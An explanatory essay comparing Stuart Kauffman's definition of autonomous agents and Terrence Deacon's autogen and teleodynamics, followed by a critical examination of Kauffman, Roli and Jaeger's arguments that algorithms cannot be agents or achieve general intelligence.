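# Terrence Deacon and Stuart Kauffman on autonomous agents and algorithmic systems

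## What does Stuart Kauffman mean by an autonomous agent?

Stuart Kauffman is an American theoretical biologist who studies the origin of life and is known for models of random networks that become ordered without natural selection. Terrence Deacon is a biological anthropologist and neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each has tried to describe the simplest physical system that acts for its own sake. Kauffman calls such a system an "autonomous agent", and Deacon's candidate is a hypothetical molecular system called the autogen. Both men deny that present AI systems are agents, for reasons based on these accounts.

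Kauffman's usual example is a bacterium in a sugar gradient. Kauffman (2000) explains in *Propagating Organization*, a chapter of his book *Investigations*, that the cell measures glucose with molecular sensors and swims by turning a flagellum, a whip-like tail, with a rotary motor. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction when the rise stops. Anyone watching would say that the bacterium is going to get food. Nobody would say this of a whirlpool, although both are collections of molecules that keep their shape by drawing on a flow. Kauffman (2002) writes in *What Is Your Question?* that physics has happenings but no "doings", which raises the question of what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. Deacon works on the same problem. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) hold that nobody has yet explained how function, purpose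 or agency could emerge from the dynamics of simple, nearly uniform elements, however complex those dynamics become.

### Work, constraints and cycles

Kauffman starts with the thermodynamic idea of work. Textbooks define work as force acting through a distance, but he prefers a definition from the chemist Peter Atkins: work is the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, meaning a few of the many ways matter could move. Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, illustrate this with a cannon. Gunpowder that burns on open ground scatters its energy in all directions. Inside a barrel, the same explosion drives a ball along one line. The barrel is a constraint that channels the explosion without being used up.

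But making the barrel took work. So work needs constraints, and constraints usually need work, though fatty molecules in water settle into a membrane unaided. Kauffman's comic example in *Propagating Organization* is a machine in which a cannonball spins a paddle wheel, the wheel winds a bucket of water up a well, and the water runs off to a bean field. In the improved version, the ball then ploughs a groove in the dirt, and the groove guides the water. One release of energy has thus built a constraint on a later one, and Kauffman thinks cells do this all the time.

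An engine goes through a work cycle, a sequence that ends where it began, so that the engine can run again, whereas a cannon has to be reloaded after it fires. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) uses the ideal heat engine of the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in which hot gas spontaneously pushes a piston out and something then has to push it back. Kauffman adds a handle to the drawing of the engine, with which a person slides the cylinder between a hot and a cold reservoir at the right moments, as gears do in a real engine. He adds the handle to show how the process is organised. He argues that science has no theory of this organisation, although it has tolerable concepts of matter, energy, entropy and information.

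The remaining ingredient is autocatalysis. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, and an autocatalytic molecule speeds up the reaction that makes more of itself. A group of molecules can also be autocatalytic together. In *Autonomous Agents*, another chapter of *Investigations*, Kauffman (2000) imagines two peptides (short chains of amino acids), A and B. A joins two fragments into a new B, and B joins two other fragments into a new A, so the pair reproduces even though neither peptide copies itself. This is a collectively autocatalytic set. Kauffman calls its defining property catalytic closure, which means that the system contains a catalyst for every reaction that needs one. Closure is a property of the whole system, including the fragments supplied to it. Given different fragments, A and B may produce molecules that catalyse nothing useful, and the system would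 then lose closure.

### The definition and its chemical example

*Investigations* combines these ideas to define an autonomous agent as a self-replicating system able to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a definition Kauffman restates in 2003. A steam engine doesn't qualify because it performs work cycles but does not replicate. More surprisingly, the famous laboratory replicators don't qualify either. The chemist Reza Ghadiri made a peptide of 32 amino acids that joins fragments of 15 and 17 amino acids into copies of itself, and Günter von Kiedrowski made short strands of DNA that do something similar. In *Autonomous Agents*, Kauffman excludes them all because their reactions only run toward equilibrium, and nothing in them restores the capacity to do work.

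To show that a system could do both, Kauffman designed one on paper. It builds on von Kiedrowski's DNA, though he does not claim that the detailed chemistry is realistic. In the 2000 book's simple spelling, the replicator is a six-letter strand, CCCGGG, and its food is two three-letter strands, GGG and CCC. The system works as follows.

1. The six-letter strand holds the two short strands side by side and joins them. Because the sequence is its own complement, the product is a second copy of the original strand.
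2. Left alone, this reaction would stop at equilibrium. The strand therefore couples it to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, an energy-rich molecule, into two single phosphates. The energy released pushes the copying past equilibrium, and the system ends up with more long strands than it would otherwise make.
3. The pyrophosphate is now spent. An electron absorbs a photon, jumps to an excited state and falls back, and the energy of its fall joins the phosphates into pyrophosphate again. One of the short strands, CCC, catalyses this step.
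4. Two feedbacks keep the steps in order, as gears would. Free phosphate binds to the long strand and makes it a faster catalyst, so that copying, once under way, rushes to completion. Pyrophosphate blocks its own resynthesis, so recharging begins in earnest only when the store has run down.

So the six-letter strand reproduces, and light and the short strands supply the energy. The engine is the loop in which pyrophosphate breaks down into single phosphates and then re-forms, so the system can repeat the cycle. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because the system as a whole loses free energy throughout.

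Kauffman and four colleagues simulated the scheme with differential equations containing thirteen adjustable constants. *Autonomous Agents* reports that the coupled system turned incoming energy into new strands more efficiently than the bare DNA reaction did, and that small random changes to the constants, followed by selection, improved it further. That is a fair answer to the worry that the definition describes something impossible. But in his talk *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) noted that although chemists had made self-reproducing molecules and molecular motors, they had never joined the two, and he estimated that doing so would take "10, 15, or 20 years". His 2025 paper with Roli, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, reports no such system.

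### How the definition grew

Unlike the DNA scheme, the bacterium treats sugar as good. Kauffman was already working toward this idea in 2000. In *A Physics of Semantics?*, a later chapter of *Investigations*, he argues that once an agent exists, an arriving molecule is "yuck" or "yum" from the agent's point of view. The agent doesn't have to be conscious. Kauffman's test is the Darwinian one of whether the molecule tends to leave more agents of that type, as food does, or fewer, as poison does.

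In 2006 Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton included this in the definition, which now had five conditions. They kept autocatalytic reproduction and the work cycle, and added a boundary around the reproducing individual, work that propagates by building further constraints, and an evolved capacity to choose and act in response to food or poison. In *Propagating Organization* (2006), Kauffman, Logan and colleagues interpret the last condition modestly. The agent must tell yuck from yum and have at least one option, such as to flee or not to flee. They consider this the minimal system to which the language of purpose rightly applies.

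The condition about work and constraints has since become the centre of the theory, under the name constraint closure. (The French theorists Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio published an account of biological organisation as closure of constraints in 2015.) Kauffman and Roli explain it with three constraints, A, B and C, and three energy-releasing processes, 1, 2 and 3:

- A channels the energy released in process 1, and the resulting work builds a B.
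- B channels process 2, which builds a C.
- C channels process 3, which builds an A.

The loop has then remade every constraint it depends on. A cell builds its own constraints. It makes enzymes, for example, and each enzyme opens one path for a reaction that could have gone several ways. The energy released along that path can help build other parts of the cell, including more enzymes. A car also has constraints, and burning petrol does work through them, but the engine doesn't build its own cylinders. Similarly, the swirling water in a whirlpool doesn't build the basin and drain that shape it.

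Kauffman, borrowing from Immanuel Kant, calls a system organised like this a Kantian whole, meaning that its parts exist for and by means of the whole. He uses this idea to define the function of a part as whichever of its effects sustains the whole. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to jiggle the fluid in the sac around it.

In the 2025 version, cells sense and categorise their surroundings, evaluate what they meet as good or bad for themselves, and act on the evaluation. Kauffman and Roli suggest that a cell's network of interacting genes has many stable patterns of activity, and that a switch from one to another can serve as a decision. Their summary makes the link between these abilities and constraint closure look clearer than it is. They write there that constraint-closed systems are agents because they carry out work cycles. The body of the paper makes the weaker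 and more believable claim that cells *can evolve* to sense and evaluate. A loop of three constraints that rebuild one another has no sensor, so evolution would have to add one.

### The evidence for autocatalytic sets

Chemists have built collectively autocatalytic sets from DNA, RNA and peptides. Kauffman and Roli's main example is a set of nine peptides from Gonen Ashkenasy's laboratory that catalyse one another's formation.

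Two studies, both with Kauffman among the authors, searched the metabolism of microbes for sets of small molecules that are collectively autocatalytic without any DNA, RNA or protein. The first found a set of 394 molecules in archaea and one of 292 in bacteria, the two branches of single-celled life without a nucleus. The two sets share a core of 175 molecules and 172 reactions, which is itself autocatalytic. The second study found such sets in all 6,700 archaea and bacteria it examined, ranging from a few dozen molecules and reactions to a few hundred. Kauffman and Roli infer that the core is older than the split between the two branches, and that sets like it may have been the first life. They argue that if self-copying RNA had come first, the metabolism that developed to supply it would not have needed to be autocatalytic.

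They caution that the small-molecule sets were identified by computation and that nobody has shown the sets reproduce in vitro, which weakens the case considerably. A network that is closed in the computation may fail in the laboratory because a reaction is too slow or a side product builds up. The shared core may well be very old, but experiments are needed to determine whether it ever lived on its own.

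Theory gives some reason to expect such sets. As the molecules in a mixture become larger and more varied, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of kinds of molecule. If each molecule has some fixed, small probability of catalysing each reaction, an autocatalytic set appears abruptly past a certain diversity, much as dots joined at random merge into one giant cluster once the lines number more than half the dots. The effect also occurs outside chemistry. Walter Fontana ran a simulation in which 50,000 small computer programs acted on one another and produced new programs. At first, programs that copied themselves took over. When Fontana banned those, sets of programs that produced one another emerged instead. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with eight programming languages and got the same result in seven.

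All this evidence concerns reproduction, but the original definition also requires a work cycle. Kauffman and Roli write that collectively autocatalytic sets achieve constraint closure, and they treat constraint-closed systems as agents. By Kauffman's own earlier standard, that conclusion is premature. In *Autonomous Agents* he said that von Kiedrowski's collectively autocatalytic pair of DNA strands was not an autonomous agent, because every reaction in such a set can release free energy without the set completing a work cycle. The 2025 paper does not report a work cycle for the nine peptides either.

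### Testing the definition

Kauffman's wording of 2000 and 2003 requires an autonomous agent to be able to reproduce itself. That excludes mules, which are almost always sterile, even though a mule looks for hay, shies from a whip, and acts on its own behalf if anything does.

Kauffman says the definition holds for all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases", which he does not name. He could reply that the mule consists of cells that do divide, but looking for hay is something the whole animal does, not its individual cells. He could also point to the mule's parents, which did reproduce, but it would be odd if whether an animal acts depended on what its relatives can do.

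A better reply starts from why the definition includes reproduction. In 2000, reproduction supplied the standard of good and bad, and food was good because it led to more agents. The 2025 paper contains another standard. Function there means sustaining the whole, and the meaning of an event for a cell comes down to "I get to exist for a while". By that standard, hay is good for a mule. The mule also rebuilds its own tissues, so it has constraint closure without offspring. Theorists of biological autonomy, a school that goes back to the biologist Francisco Varela, define agency by self-maintenance in this way. Kauffman and Roli could do the same, but they still list the ability to reproduce among the marks of a molecular agent. Reproduction probably belongs in the explanation of how agents came to exist, since selection needs it to produce sensors and motors, rather than in the definition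 of an agent.

The definition is also too broad. The DNA scheme fully satisfies the 2003 wording, but it is hard to find anything that it does on its own behalf. It takes in light and short strands as they arrive, and it cannot look for more or avoid a poison. It also has no boundary, so nothing separates one agent from the next, and it is unclear on whose behalf the scheme would be acting. Kauffman noticed the missing boundary in *Autonomous Agents*, but treated it as a practical difficulty. In a dilute solution the reactions would be too slow, so a real version would need a droplet or a surface to hold the molecules together.

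The scheme also falls short of constraint closure. The system makes only one of its two catalysts, the six-letter strand. The other, the short strand that recharges the pyrophosphate, is supplied from outside as food. Kauffman's first model of an agent would therefore fail the test he now treats as central to agency, and the additions of 2006 seem to be an admission that replication plus a work cycle was never enough.

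None of this refutes Kauffman in the ordinary sense, because he holds that definitions are useful or useless, never true or false. He also acknowledges that his procedure is circular. He began with a bacterium that acts on its own behalf, asked what such a system must be, and then ascribed purpose to whatever fitted the answer. In *A Physics of Semantics?* he calls the result "a definitional circle" and compares it with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. David Hume had argued that no statement of fact entails a statement of value, and Kauffman grants that his definition crosses that gap by stipulation. The stipulation is easy to accept for a bacterium, which people already describe as acting, but much harder to justify in unfamiliar cases. His 2000 definition does not require DNA or protein, and he left open whether galaxies, or self-reproducing patterns of light in a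 laser cavity, might qualify.

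## What does Deacon's teleodynamics require that Kauffman's agent lacks?

Deacon thinks that molecules can make one another in a complete loop without forming an agent. The loop must also keep itself from running out, and an individual must benefit when it succeeds. He calls this kind of process teleodynamics, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and set out the theory in *Incomplete Nature* (2011).

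### Three levels of dynamics

Deacon sorts physical processes into three levels, each of which depends on the one below, as Logan (2012) explains in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*. At the thermodynamic level, differences even out, as when sugar spreads through tea until its concentration is the same everywhere. The second level is self-organisation, which Deacon calls morphodynamics. Here order appears for as long as something outside keeps disturbing the system. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below can form a honeycomb of circulating cells. The third level, teleodynamics, includes living things, and Deacon holds that it arises only when self-organising processes link up in a particular way.

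Deacon argues that self-organisation alone can't explain life because it is self-undermining. The circulating oil carries heat upward faster than still oil would, so it evens out the temperature difference that drives it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, grant that this does no harm while the burner stays on, but once the burner is off, the pattern hastens its own end. They also object that the heating and the material determine the pattern's form, so no "self" is responsible for it, and that the pattern cannot copy itself but only disturb the fluid next to it.

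Some versions of this argument rely on the maximum entropy production principle, a disputed claim that systems driven from outside settle into whatever pattern most quickly uses up the difference driving them. In *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life* (2014), Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi correctly said that their case did not depend on the principle. Their case requires only that the oil does nothing to keep the burner lit, whereas an organism does a great deal to keep itself fed.

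An organism needs self-organising chemistry to build its order, but it has to restrain that chemistry before the supplies run out.

### How the autogen works

Deacon's solution is a hypothetical molecular system that he first called an autocell and now calls an autogen, or autogenic virus. Like a virus, it has a shell of interlocking molecules, but it makes its own parts and needs no host. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) give a version with two catalysts, C and F, and two food molecules, A and D.

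1. F turns A into more C, and C turns D into more F. Each catalyst thus makes the other, and the reaction accelerates.
2. The reaction that makes F also releases a by-product, G. Molecules of G fit together like tiles, and where they are plentiful they close up into a shell, as the coat proteins of a virus do.
3. G is most plentiful where catalysis is fastest, so shells tend to form around the catalysts.
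4. The closed shell separates the catalysts from their food. Catalysis stops, and the autogen becomes inert.
5. Eventually heat or a knock breaks the shell. If there is food nearby, catalysis starts again and makes new catalysts and new G, and the shell re-forms. If the pieces scatter while food is abundant, two or more autogens may form in place of one.

Each process would soon fail without the other. Free catalysts would use up their food and drift apart, but the shell holds them together and stops catalysis before the food is gone. A growing shell would use up the G in the surrounding solution and stop growing, but catalysis keeps replacing it. While the autogen is shut, fresh food can diffuse back into the depleted area. The arrangement can still fail, because catalysts that scatter too far before a shell closes will never come back together.

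A closed autogen lasts because its shell is stable. Unlike a cell, it does no work to stay in existence. The shell assembles much as a crystal grows, and Deacon and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that structures of this kind owe their stability to reaching equilibrium. This complicates the claim he made with García-Valdecasas in 2023 that both reciprocal catalysis and shell assembly must be far from equilibrium.

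### Why Deacon says that the autogen has an end

The autogen's molecules are replaced as it breaks and repairs itself, but its two processes still depend on each other. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence the hologenic constraint, meaning that it makes the parts into a whole, and argue that it represents an end.

Their argument starts from human purposes. A driver who means to reach the other side of town doesn't know in advance every turn and stop on the way. The intention rules out most routes and leaves the rest open. In the same way, the hologenic constraint limits the chemistry to outcomes that restore the constraint, whichever particular molecules take part. García-Valdecasas and Deacon use "represent" as biologists do when they say that a stretch of DNA represents the sequence of a protein, with no suggestion of a mind. They attribute three marks of representation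 to the autogen:

- **Normativity.** The autogen's tendency to rebuild itself has its own survival as a result, so events can go well or badly for it.
- **Memory.** The organisation persists while the material changes.
- **Discrimination.** The autogen responds differently to being broken and to being whole.

Memory is the most convincing of these, because a repaired autogen would have its old organisation in new molecules. Discrimination is the least convincing. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the system must be able to compare its two states, and that the hologenic constraint provides the standard. But breakage only lets food reach the catalysts, and it is hard to see how that amounts to a comparison.

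They also consider the objection that crystals pass on their form too. They answer that a crystal is not organised to counter disruption, and that one part of it represents another only to an outside observer. The first point is weak, because a chipped crystal in a saturated solution will grow back. A better answer is that the crystal takes its building blocks ready-made from the solution, while the autogen makes its own shell and the catalysts that produce it. But that difference is circular production, which Kauffman's account already includes.

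### The objection to autocatalytic sets and closure

Deacon counts collective autocatalysis as self-organisation, which puts Kauffman's autocatalytic sets at the second of Deacon's levels. According to Logan, Deacon concludes in *Incomplete Nature* that autocatalysis promotes itself but does not regulate or preserve itself. In 2014, Deacon and colleagues described how such a set would fade in open solution as ingredients ran short, the catalysts diffused apart, and reverse reactions caught up with the forward ones. The members of the set produce one another, but nothing in the chemistry protects that relationship.

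Several theorists, including Kauffman and Clayton, have suggested enclosing the set of catalysts in a container like a cell. Deacon and colleagues reply that "confinement isn't unity, only proximity". The container must let in the materials the catalysts need while keeping the catalysts inside. It must also grow more slowly than its contents, because surface area increases as the two-thirds power of volume. When the contents double, the container's surface should grow by only about 59 per cent. Something has to coordinate these two rates, and Deacon and colleagues object that theories of self-production assume this regulation instead of explaining it.

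In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, the philosopher García-Valdecasas (2021) claims that nothing benefits from the reactions in an autocatalytic set. Suppose that A catalyses the formation of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The new A is a different molecule from the old one, so the old one gains nothing. He argues that the type of molecule and the set gain nothing either, because types and sets are only abstractions. The reactions therefore have no norm, since there is nothing for which they could go right or wrong.

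Deacon makes a similar case against Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's theory of constraint closure, and most of his argument also applies to Kauffman's. He says that constraints that support one another are still a collection until a second-order constraint binds them into an individual and resists the individual's dissolution. He adds that a useful effect is not automatically a purpose. Hearts are necessary for both circulation and heart attacks, but only circulation is their function, because only circulation benefits the animal. This point has little force against Kauffman, whose definition of function already excludes heart attacks.

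### What Kauffman can reply

Deacon builds on Kauffman at least as much as he criticises him. On page 392 of *Incomplete Nature*, he quotes a private communication from Kauffman. According to Logan, the passage describes two surprises. The first is that energy does work only when something constrains its release, and yet building the constraint takes work too. The second is that "constraints are information and information is constraint". Logan, who wrote a paper with Kauffman on the subject, recalls that the second idea began as his own half-joking variation on Marshall McLuhan's slogan "the medium is the message". Kauffman endorsed Deacon's book as "stunningly original".

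Kauffman's best reply is that his later accounts already contain most of what Deacon asks for. The 2006 conditions include a boundary. Kauffman and Roli's 2025 paper adds spatial closure, which requires the system to hold its parts together in one place. In Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, Kauffman lists membranes among the constraints that a cell rebuilds through its own work. The objection about confinement applies to a container supplied from outside, but is much weaker against a membrane that the system makes for itself.

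Kauffman could also claim the autogen as an example of his own theory, because it is a small case of constraint closure. Its catalysts channel the reactions that build the shell, and the shell preserves the catalysts by limiting diffusion. The second-order constraint is not an extra component, but the fact that one molecule, G, is both a product of the catalysis and the material of the shell. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, however, wrote in 2023 that the autogen is defined by its thermodynamic organisation and not by constraint closure.

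Deacon requires a system's processes to limit one another as well as support one another. Kauffman and Roli's loop of three constraints counts as closed even if it uses up its supplies quickly and collapses. Deacon's added requirement rules out loops that closure alone would admit, and it explains how a system could survive a shortage. Kauffman's DNA scheme does have a brake on recharging, but the brake only times the cycle and does nothing to hold the system together.

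The claim about the beneficiary is much weaker. García-Valdecasas rejects the autocatalytic set as a beneficiary because its molecules are always being replaced and the set itself is an abstraction. But the autogen's molecules are also new after each repair, and what persists is a relation that he and Deacon describe as "neither chemical nor molecular". They say this relation continues even while the broken pieces are dispersed, so a single body can't be what makes the autogen an individual. If a persisting relation can be the beneficiary in an autogen, Kauffman can say the same of an autocatalytic set that maintains its own membrane.

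### The two models compared

Kauffman's DNA scheme and Deacon's basic autogen are each meant to be about as simple as their author's theory allows, and they have different strengths.

| | Kauffman's DNA scheme | Deacon's basic autogen |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The long strand makes copies of itself whenever the cycle runs | Occurs only if an autogen breaks up where food is abundant |
| Energy use at rest | Has no resting state, and runs while light and food last | None |
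| Repair | None | Re-forms its shell after damage |
| Evaluation of surroundings | None | None, though a variant opens more readily near food |

Kauffman's original definition requires an agent to reproduce, which excludes mules because they are sterile. Deacon emphasizes repair instead, so a mule counts as teleodynamic, as would an autogen that repaired itself forever and never multiplied. Reproduction matters to Deacon because it lets autogens evolve.

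It is harder to say whether the autogen meets Kauffman's energy requirement. Kauffman says that the cells in a human body are doing work cycles "all the time", whereas a closed autogen does nothing. That need not disqualify it, because his definition requires only the ability to perform a work cycle, and a dormant bacterial spore is inactive too. Deacon and colleagues cite Kauffman's requirement and say that the autogen meets it, since re-forming the shell restores the capacity to re-form it again. By the standard that ruled out the laboratory replicators, this is doubtful, because catalysis in the basic autogen only speeds up reactions that are already favourable. The shell also reopens only when something outside disturbs it, much as a cannon can fire again only after someone reloads it. Deacon and colleagues sketch a more elaborate autogen that captures pyrophosphate and uses it to drive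 otherwise improbable reactions. That version comes much closer to Kauffman's engine, though they call the scenario "fanciful".

The basic autogen also falls short of Kauffman's condition that an agent must tell food from poison and have some choice of response. It breaks open as readily in a barren solution as in a rich one. Deacon and colleagues therefore proposed a variant in which food molecules stick to the shell and weaken it. This autogen tends to open where it can rebuild and to stay shut where it can't, so it should leave more descendants than the basic kind. Deacon and colleagues say the bound molecules give it information about its surroundings. The variant has one signal and two possible responses, which is close to the minimum that Kauffman and his colleagues described in 2006, but it detects only food, not poison.

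### Does the end make any difference?

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that the autogen's supposed purpose has no effect on what it does. Their test, the participation criterion, requires end-directed behaviour to differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour without an end. The difference must not come from physical processes that already have a sufficient explanation. The autogen fails because its chemistry accounts for everything that happens, so including the purpose would not improve a prediction made from the reactions alone.

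García-Valdecasas and Deacon can answer that the end is a physical disposition, which a system can have or lose. If a chemist kept the same catalysts but chose a reaction that released no G, and instead supplied G evenly through the solution, shells would form anywhere and most would be empty. A broken autogen would then have no special tendency to close up around its catalysts, so the coupling makes a measurable difference. Froese and colleagues would not accept this answer, because the coupling is itself ordinary chemistry. But their criterion then excludes every theory that explains purpose in physical terms, including Kauffman's, and the dispute is about whether such a theory can succeed.

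Their own proposal is that purposes appear in the body as extra unpredictability, which physiology alone cannot explain. They admit that applying it to thermodynamics is speculative. The proposal would also be hard to confirm, since unexplained noise in a living body could have many other sources.

Froese's other, more serious criticism is that the autogen avoids burning through its energy only by tending to stop altogether, and it stays stopped until something breaks it. Organisms speed up, slow down and start things on their own. According to Froese and colleagues, Deacon replied in 2023 that he had deliberately left out the capacity to initiate behaviour, because a simpler model need not explain where a store of energy came from. That is a reasonable choice in a model of how purpose began, but it makes the autogen a poor model of agency if agency means what Kauffman's bacterium does when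 it swims toward sugar.

The autogen was still hypothetical in 2024. Deacon and colleagues described it in 2014 as "only conceptual" but probably realisable, and in 2023 Deacon and García-Valdecasas called it "potentially realizable". Their 2024 paper presents it as a model that chemists could test, but reports no experiment. The website Information Philosopher describes computer simulation of such coupled processes as Deacon's major work, but gives no results. Chemists already know of catalysts that make one another and shells that assemble themselves. The untested step is finding a set of catalysts whose by-product forms a shell quickly enough to trap them before they drift apart.

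## Why does Kauffman hold that an algorithm cannot be an agent?

Kauffman made his fullest case against AI agency in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), written with Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna. They conclude that no algorithm can achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). They count anything that a universal Turing machine could run as an algorithm. Such a machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run every program an ordinary computer can.

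Kauffman makes two arguments, and either could be right without the other. The first, about goals, is that an algorithm does nothing to keep itself in existence, so nothing matters to it. The second, about novelty, is that an algorithm cannot discover new uses for an object, because nobody can list such uses in advance or deduce one from another.

### Nothing matters to an algorithm

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what surroundings offer an animal, whether helpful or harmful. A step affords climbing, and a locked door blocks the way. But a step is an opportunity only for someone with a reason to go up, so Roli and colleagues hold that affordances require goals. Having a goal means wanting something, and wanting requires needs.

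They trace an organism's needs to constraint closure, since an organism has to keep rebuilding its own constraints or die. Once it also rebuilds its own boundary, it can regulate its interactions with its surroundings and choose actions according to what is good or bad for it.

A program does not rebuild the machine it runs on. People supply the electricity, replace broken parts and decide what counts as success. A chess program selects winning moves because its designers built it to, and losing has no effect on it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends the point to large language models. He argues that an algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf, whereas nobody told organisms to stay alive. He would rename the field "algorithmic mimicry", and he predicts that any real AGI will come out of a biological laboratory. He still distinguished organisms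 from machines in a 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*.

Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own internal history. This is wrong for most programs. A program with a memory can respond to the same input differently on different days, and a language model's answer depends on billions of numbers acquired in training. They could reply that the training data were inputs too, but a bacterium's organisation also came from its ancestors and their surroundings. The argument from goals doesn't depend on this claim.

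That argument concerns what a system is, so it would still hold for an algorithm that outperformed people at every task. Roli and colleagues include the ability to set one's own goals in their definition of AGI, and by their definition the argument from goals is enough to rule out AGI however capable algorithms become.

### The engine block and the coconut

Roli and colleagues say that an engine block has an indefinite number of uses, because new ones keep appearing as goals and surroundings change. Besides being part of a car, it can serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Kauffman calls the possibilities within one step of the present the "adjacent possible", and each step opens up others. The uses also don't follow from one another. Someone who knows that the block can hold down paper can infer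 that it is heavy, but not that its corners can crack coconuts.

Suppose that a planning program has the engine block down as a paperweight and must open a coconut. Roli and colleagues grant that it could deduce the answer from three pieces of information:

- The block has rigid, sharp corners.
- Breakable things break when they hit rigid, sharp corners.
- Coconuts are breakable.

But whoever supplied this list had already made the discovery. Roli and colleagues call a program's stock of objects, properties and relations its ontology, and they compare it to a box of LEGO. The bricks allow an enormous number of combinations, but all of them follow from how the bricks fit together. Once sticky tape and a cutter are added, nobody can say in advance what the parts are. Learning from examples doesn't help, they argue, because it works with categories that the program already has. No amount of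 evidence that engine blocks can serve as paperweights will reveal that they can also crack coconuts.

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block. By moving at random and bumping into the block, the robot may find that it is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that these properties are relevant to opening the coconut, while the block's moving to the left is not. The solution may also take several steps, with no sign of progress until the coconut opens. They conclude that the robot can't open the coconut unless someone has programmed in the solution.

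Kauffman and Roli (2023) retell the example in *What is consciousness?* and conclude that a robot "can rarely find" such a sequence in the time available. This is much weaker than the earlier claim that finding one is impossible, since engineers can make a slow search faster.

### The argument in terms of sets

Kauffman and Roli (2021) had already given the argument from novelty a mathematical form in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. They were writing about evolution, in which, for example, a fish's lung with some water in it became the swim bladder, an organ that controls buoyancy. They argue that the possible uses of a thing do not form a set, so no mathematics based on set theory can describe how new uses arise. This would be a severe limit, since nearly all modern mathematics can be built on set theory. They give three main reasons.

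1. By the axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if they have the same members. Nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block, so the axiom fails.
2. Uses cannot supply the numbers. One definition of zero would here become the set of objects with exactly no uses, and Kauffman and Roli deny that there are any. Another way to build the numbers needs a rule that takes each one to the next, and uses have no such order.
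3. The axiom of choice is equivalent to the claim that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty part has a first member. Uses have no order, so this axiom fails too.

None of these reasons is convincing. Extensionality states what makes two sets identical, but does not require that anyone can prove they are. Mathematicians often reason about the sets of inputs on which computer programs eventually stop, even though no general method can determine whether two programs stop on the same inputs. If the second reason were sound, nobody could count apples, since no apple is the successor of another. The axiom of choice guarantees only that some ordering exists, not that the ordering means anything.

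Kauffman and Roli's argument about prediction is stronger. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection or assigned a probability to that use. Forecasters cannot calculate the odds of possible outcomes if they cannot name them. But this is a limit on forecasting new uses, and a person or machine can still find a use that nobody forecast.

In the published referee reports on *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer noted that the argument excludes only mathematics based on sets, and asked whether the obstacle lies in human knowledge or in the world. Kauffman and Roli answered that it is "ontological", meaning that it lies in the world, but in the article they say that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". If the limit is only on what people can know, it implies nothing about what a machine can do. They also allow that someone may invent new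 kinds of mathematics that avoid the problem.

### Does "unlistable" mean "uncomputable"?

A program needs a procedure that works on each case as it comes up, and this doesn't require a list of the cases in advance. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the right answer to sums that nobody has ever written down. People can't list the uses of a screwdriver in advance either, and they still find new ones.

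In one sense, the uses can be listed. Any use that someone can describe in English is a finite string of letters, and a simple program could print all such strings, shortest first. The list would eventually include cracking coconuts on an engine block, among a great deal of gibberish. Kauffman and Roli discuss a similar collection, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, and observe that only a reader's understanding separates a book from random letters. This is true, but the difficulty is then in recognising good uses rather than listing them. A robot can recognise some good uses by testing them, for example by hitting the coconut on the engine block and checking whether it has opened.

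The argument from novelty therefore depends on the premise that a program can never get beyond its starting ontology. This is a fair description of the planning program. Deep learning is a harder case, because nobody writes down the categories a neural network ends up using. Roli and colleagues reply that the ontology is still implicit in the algorithm and its training, and that designers choose the measure of success. Jaeger argues similarly that algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined data, while organisms live in a "large world" where information is scarce and ambiguous.

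But a fixed kind of input does not determine which concepts a system can form. The human eye has only a few types of receptor, yet people can form the concept of a coconut-cracker. If a network's implicit ontology includes everything it could ever work out from its inputs, then an organism has an implicit ontology in the same sense, and neither can go beyond its own. The remark about the measure of success is sound, but it belongs to the argument from goals.

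Blind search can also succeed. In 2023 Kauffman and Roli wrote that organisms without conscious experience could find new affordances only by stumbling on them and keeping them through natural selection. They added that this is slow but works. A robot that varies its actions and keeps the successful ones does something similar.

Chess and music programs often surprise people. Roli and colleagues attribute this surprise only to the observer's limits, because the programs' behaviour still follows from their rules. That is correct, but anyone who thinks that brains obey physical laws can say the same about human creativity.

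They give more weight to the objection that an algorithm might imitate an agent so well that no test could tell the two apart. They answer that their account of agency explains more than the alternative, since it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a good defence of the argument from goals, because a perfect imitation could still lack needs. But it does not defend the argument from novelty, which concludes that organisms do things no algorithm can do. That conclusion would be false if an algorithm could imitate everything that organisms do.

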